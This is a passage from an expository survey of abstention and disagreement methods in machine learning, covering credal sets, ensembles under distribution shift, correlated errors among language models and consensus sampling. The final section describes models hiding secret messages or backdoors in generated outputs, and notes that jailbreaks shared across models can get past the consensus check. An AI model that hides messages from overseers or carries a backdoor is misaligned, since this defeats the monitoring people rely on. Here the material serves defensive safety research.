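On the tumour scans, robust conformal reached 93% mostly by assigning both possible labels to an image. Its average set size was 1.79, which means that about four in five images received both. SET-COVER gave much more informative sets but missed the target for 29% of patients. The scans come from only 43 patients, far fewer than the theory requires even for a linear classifier, so these results are empirical and the theoretical guarantee does not cover them.

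### Keeping a set of distributions

*Credal learning* also starts from several training sets, but it keeps a set of distributions instead of a set of labels or hypotheses. In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) use the training sets to construct a *credal set*, a convex set of distributions that they assume contains the one that generates the next data set. The learner still outputs a single hypothesis, chosen by ERM on labelled examples from that data set, and never abstains.

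For a finite class that contains a perfect hypothesis, the credal-set bound on the learned hypothesis's error is never worse than the earlier bound for ERM. It can be better because the union bound covers only hypotheses that make errors under at least one distribution in the credal set. If the test inputs come from a different member of the credal set than the training inputs, the bound grows by the set's *diameter*, the largest total variation distance between any two of its members.

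One way to build a credal set is to take a single distribution and replace a share of it with any other distribution. If that share is 10%, the set's diameter is at most 0.1, so a bound of 1% becomes 11%, as it did with the total variation bound. If an adversary can send the same bad input every time, the set must include a distribution concentrated on that input, which makes the set's diameter close to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

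## Approximating the consistent set for neural networks and language models

The exact unanimity rule is useless for a large neural network. Suppose the network can fit any labels on its training inputs and on one new input, x. Then for every possible label of x, some setting of the weights fits the training examples and gives x that label. C(x) therefore contains every label, so the learner abstains on every input it has not seen in training.

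Many of the networks that disagree are strange. For example, one may label a single photograph of a cat "truck" and classify every other image normally. To get any answers, practical methods either sample the networks that ordinary training produces, which can miss the ones that disagree, or restrict the class of networks until agreement is possible, which can exclude the correct one.

### Networks that tie in testing and differ elsewhere

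*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do about equally well on fresh data from P. These models need not fit every training example, so they form a looser set than the consistent set. To sample from this set, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. They also trained 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, that differed only in the last stage of training.

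The ResNet-50 copies had an average accuracy of 75.9% on the ordinary ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated images.

Disagreement also rose under shift. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 50.9% of its images, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet test images from the same classes. An ensemble that abstains when its members disagree would therefore abstain more often on ObjectNet, which is the desired behavior.

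But the answers on which they still agreed were much less reliable. The average accuracy on ObjectNet was 25.9%, so two copies can both have been right on at most 25.9% of the images. They agreed on 49.1%, so on at least 23.2% of the images they gave the same wrong label. The same subtraction works for the other results:

| Model and test images | Average accuracy | Share on which a pair agrees | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
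| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9% | 84.0% | at least 10% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 25.9% | 49.1% | at least 47% |
| BiT, ImageNet | 86.2% | 93.6% | at least 8% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 52.0% | 74.7% | at least 30% |

A larger ensemble would agree less often and would probably be right more often when it did.

### How much a sample can miss

An *ensemble* is a set of models trained separately for the same task. If we treat its members as random draws from the consistent set, we can calculate how often they miss a disagreement. Suppose 5% of consistent models disagree with the rest on some input. The probability that ten independent draws include none of these models is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Getting this below 5% takes 59 draws, or 299 if only 1% of the models disagree. An adversary who can query the ensemble can search for inputs on which all ten members give the same wrong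 answer, and send only those.

Two random draws were enough for the linear mappings of Khani and colleagues, because when any consistent mappings disagree on an input, the disagreement is never rare. In the two-word problem, gradient descent on the squared loss never changes the difference between the contributions of a and b, so two runs from different random starting points end at different mappings and reveal the disagreement on the input a alone. No theorem of this kind covers neural networks, where the hypotheses that disagree with the rest on an input may be a tiny part of the consistent set.

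The draws also have to vary. If every run in the two-word problem starts with both contributions at zero, every run ends at "1 and 1", and even a thousand runs will agree about the word "a". Networks trained on the same data by the same method have a milder form of this problem. Training is more likely to produce some hypotheses than others, and if it never reaches the part of the set that contains the truth, more runs won't help. Agreement in an ensemble is therefore only evidence that an answer is right, and we have to measure how strong that evidence is.

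On ordinary test images, disagreement among the members of an ensemble is not always better evidence of error than a classifier's confidence. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) compared the two by averaging the error rate on answered images over all levels of coverage (the fraction of images answered). The average was 4.5% when the ensemble abstained first on the images with the most disagreement, and 3.1% when it abstained first on those with the lowest confidence, measured as the probability of the top class.

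*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that ensembles improved the order in which a classifier accepts images on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Its tests under shift included tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. As shifts grew, selective classifiers became confident about more of their wrong answers.

An ensemble can also be made from copies of one model saved at different points in training, which takes less compute than training several models. *Agreement versus Softmax under Spatial Disambiguation* (2026) used ten such copies of a model that locates the object a query refers to. All ten agreed on 18.4% of ambiguous queries, and 35.3% of those unanimous answers were wrong. When a confidence threshold was used to select the same share of queries for the final copy alone, 29.4% of its answers were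 wrong.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies might seem to be more independent draws. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) asked four models from different families the same questions and accepted an answer only if all four gave it:

| Questions | Accuracy when answering everything | Coverage when unanimous | Accuracy when unanimous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
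| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| AIME-2024 (competition mathematics) | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% |

The perfect score on AIME-2024 is weak evidence because the panel agreed on only 10 of the 30 problems. A panel with a true error rate of 26% would still get all 10 right about 5% of the time. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are hard multiple-choice exams, unanimous answers were right only 76.9% and 70.2% of the time. The paper attributes this limit on accuracy to errors that all four models share.

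*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same errors, using more than 350 models. When two models both got a question with three wrong options wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

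More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. On the questions with three wrong options, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average matched other models' wrong answers about 5.5 percentage points more often. Having the same developer added only 2.2 points. Replacing a panel's models with more accurate ones may therefore reduce its errors but make the remaining errors harder to detect by disagreement.

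*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even stronger agreement on wrong answers. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Requiring unanimity is stricter than taking a majority vote, though, and it can still work here. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer for at most 1.6%. If they all agreed on half of the questions, at least 96.8% of those answers would be correct.

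Forecasts show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the three models' errors have equal variance, averaging their forecasts removes only about 15% of that variance, rather than the 67% it would remove if the errors were independent.

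One can also sample a single model several times. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) perturbs a model's internal reasoning to produce several paths and compares their answers. Across five models and three benchmarks, the error rate was typically 40% to 70% when few paths agreed and generally below 15% when all did. Disagreement between paths therefore helps identify doubtful answers, but every path comes from the same trained model, so an error that the noise does not remove will appear in all of them.

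*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) instead trains several *adapters*, small sets of extra weights for a language model, and uses their disagreement to decide when to answer. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the method answered only 3.6% to 7.6% of prompts that the researchers had corrupted. A method based on how much one model's answers vary in meaning could not be made strict enough to avoid answering most of them. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the adapter method answered almost no prompts, even uncorrupted ones, when given the relevant passage.

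### Training a model to disagree

Another approach is to train a classifier to disagree, rather than rely on a random sample to contain one that does. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start with a trained classifier h and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, then train a second classifier, the *critic*, to agree with h on training inputs and disagree with it on test inputs. Rejectron's search has the same aim, but Rosenfeld and Garg's critic is a linear function of features or scores that the network has already computed, and their search is approximate.

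The *disagreement discrepancy* is the critic's rate of disagreement with h on test inputs minus its rate on training inputs. If the critic were the true rule, this would equal the increase in h's error from P to Q. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the true rule's discrepancy is no larger than that of the critic they find. The error of h under Q is then at most the sum of its error under P, the critic's discrepancy, and an allowance for finite samples.

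Suppose h has a 5% error under P, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of training inputs and 30% of test inputs. The bound is 5% + (30% − 2%) = 33%, plus the allowance. With 10,000 held-out inputs from each distribution and a failure probability of 1%, the allowance is about 3.4 percentage points. With 68 test inputs, the size of the smallest test sets in their experiments, the allowance is more than 18 points.

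Across 11 image benchmarks, the bound held in 98.9% of cases when the critic used only the network's final scores. The bound differed from the true error by 15 points on average. Four earlier methods for estimating accuracy had smaller average gaps, of 7 to 11 points, but they overestimated accuracy in 70% to 88% of cases. When the critic used all the features, the bound always held, but the average gap was 28 points.

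The assumption is less plausible for networks trained specifically to make training and test inputs hard to tell apart. A critic that agrees with h on one group and disagrees on the other would tell them apart, so this training also makes critics hard to find. For these networks, the bound based on final scores held in only 75% of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg defend the assumption by arguing that nobody chose the test distribution to defeat h. This defense doesn't cover an adversary, who could look for inputs that h gets wrong but on which no linear critic can disagree with h without also disagreeing on training inputs.

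The same objective can produce a varied ensemble if each new model fits the training labels while disagreeing with the earlier ones on unlabelled inputs. The choice of loss matters when there are more than two labels. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the losses used by Chuang and colleagues (2020) and Pagliardini and colleagues (2023) can be very low for a classifier that still mostly agrees with the model it should disagree with. Their replacement loss found more disagreement, and with two labels it reduces to ordinary training on reversed labels.

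Finding a dissenter that fits every training example settles that the learner should abstain, but a failed search proves nothing unless it was exhaustive.

### Keeping only smooth output layers

Khosravani makes an exhaustive check possible by fixing the *encoder*, the part of the network that turns images into numbers, and varying only the output layer, within the margin limit described earlier. With labels for 500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the method could certify about 85% of the test images when the labelled ones were chosen either at random or to cover as many others as possible. It could certify only 42% when they were chosen to be as far apart as possible.

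A certificate proves only that the permitted output layers agree, and Khosravani states that correctness needs further assumptions. The encoder is itself a point estimate. If it places a cartoon cat among photographs of dogs, every permitted output layer may classify the cartoon as a dog. The limits on the margins also come from one trained output layer, so the class always contains that layer but is not guaranteed to contain the true rule.

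The method cannot extend its coverage by learning from its own answers. Khosravani proves that adding certified answers to the labelled examples rules out no further output layers, because every output layer still in the consistent set already gives those answers. On the inputs the method answered, its error rate was competitive with that of confidence thresholds, but thresholds could reach higher coverage. The experiments used the standard test images of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with encoders trained on the training images of the same datasets, so they did not test the method under distribution shift.

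### Deciding when to trust a single model

Other methods estimate where a single model tends to be wrong, without approximating the consistent set. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) score an input by a *likelihood ratio*, which is its probability among inputs the classifier gets right divided by its probability among inputs the classifier gets wrong. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, implies that a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest errors for any given share of correct answers rejected.

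The true ratio is unknown, so Heng and Soh estimate it from labelled training examples. One version compares the input's distance to nearby examples the classifier got right with its distance to nearby examples the classifier got wrong. Another fits Gaussian distributions to the two groups. Both work best when combined with a score from the classifier's outputs, such as the gap between its two highest scores.

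They tested these selectors on ImageNet and six shifted versions of it, such as sketches and corrupted photographs, mixing the shifted images with ordinary ones. For CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the error rate averaged over all levels of coverage fell from 8.4% with ordinary confidence to 5.0% with the best combination. Selecting by the gap between the two highest scores alone gave 5.7%. On product reviews from a shifted source, the error rate fell only from 13.9% to 13.6%.

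These results are evidence about the shifts tested. The optimality theorem does not extend them to other shifts, because it requires the true ratio for the inputs the learner will face, while the estimates come from training examples. The distance method also needs examples that the classifier got wrong, so a network that fits all of its training data would need a separate labelled set.

A more conservative rule limits how much the learner relies on its classifier for each input. If the learner knows P and Q, it can answer an input x with probability min(1, d × P(x)/Q(x)), where the user chooses the limit d, and otherwise pass x to a person. The fraction of test inputs it answers wrongly is then at most d times the classifier's error rate under P, wherever the errors occur. For example, if the error rate is 1% and d = 5, the learner answers at most 5% of test inputs wrongly.

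This works even if the adversary sends only copies of one bad input. If that input has a probability of one in a million under P, the learner answers only five copies in a million. It would treat copies of an equally rare easy input the same way, because its decision to answer depends only on how common inputs are, not on whether the training examples determine their labels. The learner never answers in a blind spot, where P(x) is 0. The proof is simple, but it requires accurate probabilities for P and Q, which are hard to obtain for images or text.

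### Consensus among models that may be unsafe

When a language model writes a paragraph or a program, many outputs are acceptable, and two good models will almost never produce the same one. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) therefore compares the probabilities that different models give to one output. The purpose is safety, since a model could hide a secret message in an image or a vulnerability in a long program, and earlier results show that this may be impossible to detect by inspecting the output. Comparing the probabilities can reveal it, because a model that encodes a message gives its own output a far higher probability than an ordinary model would.

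The user supplies k models, a number s of them that the user believes are safe, and a number of attempts R. Nobody needs to know which models are the safe ones. The algorithm does the following:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and sample an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Accept y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these, divided by the average of all k.
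4. If y is not accepted, try again, and abstain after R failed attempts.

Suppose k = 3, s = 2, and the three models give y the probabilities 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40. The two smallest average 0.025 and all three average 0.15, so the algorithm accepts y with probability 1/6. It would always accept an output if all three models gave it the same nonzero probability, and would never accept one if two of them gave it probability zero.

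In each attempt, the chance of producing a given y is the average of all k probabilities multiplied by the acceptance probability. This product equals the average of the s smallest probabilities, so it is no more than the average over any s models, including the s safest. Summing over unsafe outputs and R attempts shows that the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If those models produce something unsafe once in a million responses and R = 10, the algorithm does so at most once in 100,000, whatever the other models do. Lowering s means the algorithm relies on fewer models being safe but abstains more often. Abstentions can be reduced by raising R, but this allows more risk.

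This guarantee is proven, but an algorithm that always abstains would also satisfy it. For the algorithm to give answers, the safe models must *overlap*, meaning that they give substantial probability to the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues measure the overlap by adding up, over all outputs, the smallest probability that any safe model gives each output. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, then with R attempts the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for R = 10 and first falls below 1% at R = 44. If no two models overlap, the algorithm always abstains.

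Overlap can be high for a yes-or-no question. If one model assigns yes a probability of 0.9 and another assigns it 0.8, their overlap is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. For long free-form text, overlap may shrink exponentially with length, even between harmless models. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation and mostly leave increasing overlap to future research.

One experiment ran consensus sampling on an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B, with 30 prompts. Two of the three sources generated ordinary images, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would give an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned such an image, and its abstention rate fell from 37% for R = 1 to 0% for R = 4.

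The test was easy because both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third source put all its probability on its own image. The formula predicts abstention rates here of about 50% for R = 1 and 6% for R = 4, which is compatible with the results on 30 prompts. With so few prompts, the experiment alone can't rule out a true rate of unsafe images as high as 12%.

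The guarantee applies to one response at a time. A response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a hidden message, which is about 2.3 bits for R = 4. The card number takes 67 bits, so the bound does not rule out leaking all of it over 29 responses.

Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors than against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the models. But some jailbreaks work on many models, and if all k models assign similar probabilities to the same harmful answer, the algorithm accepts it.
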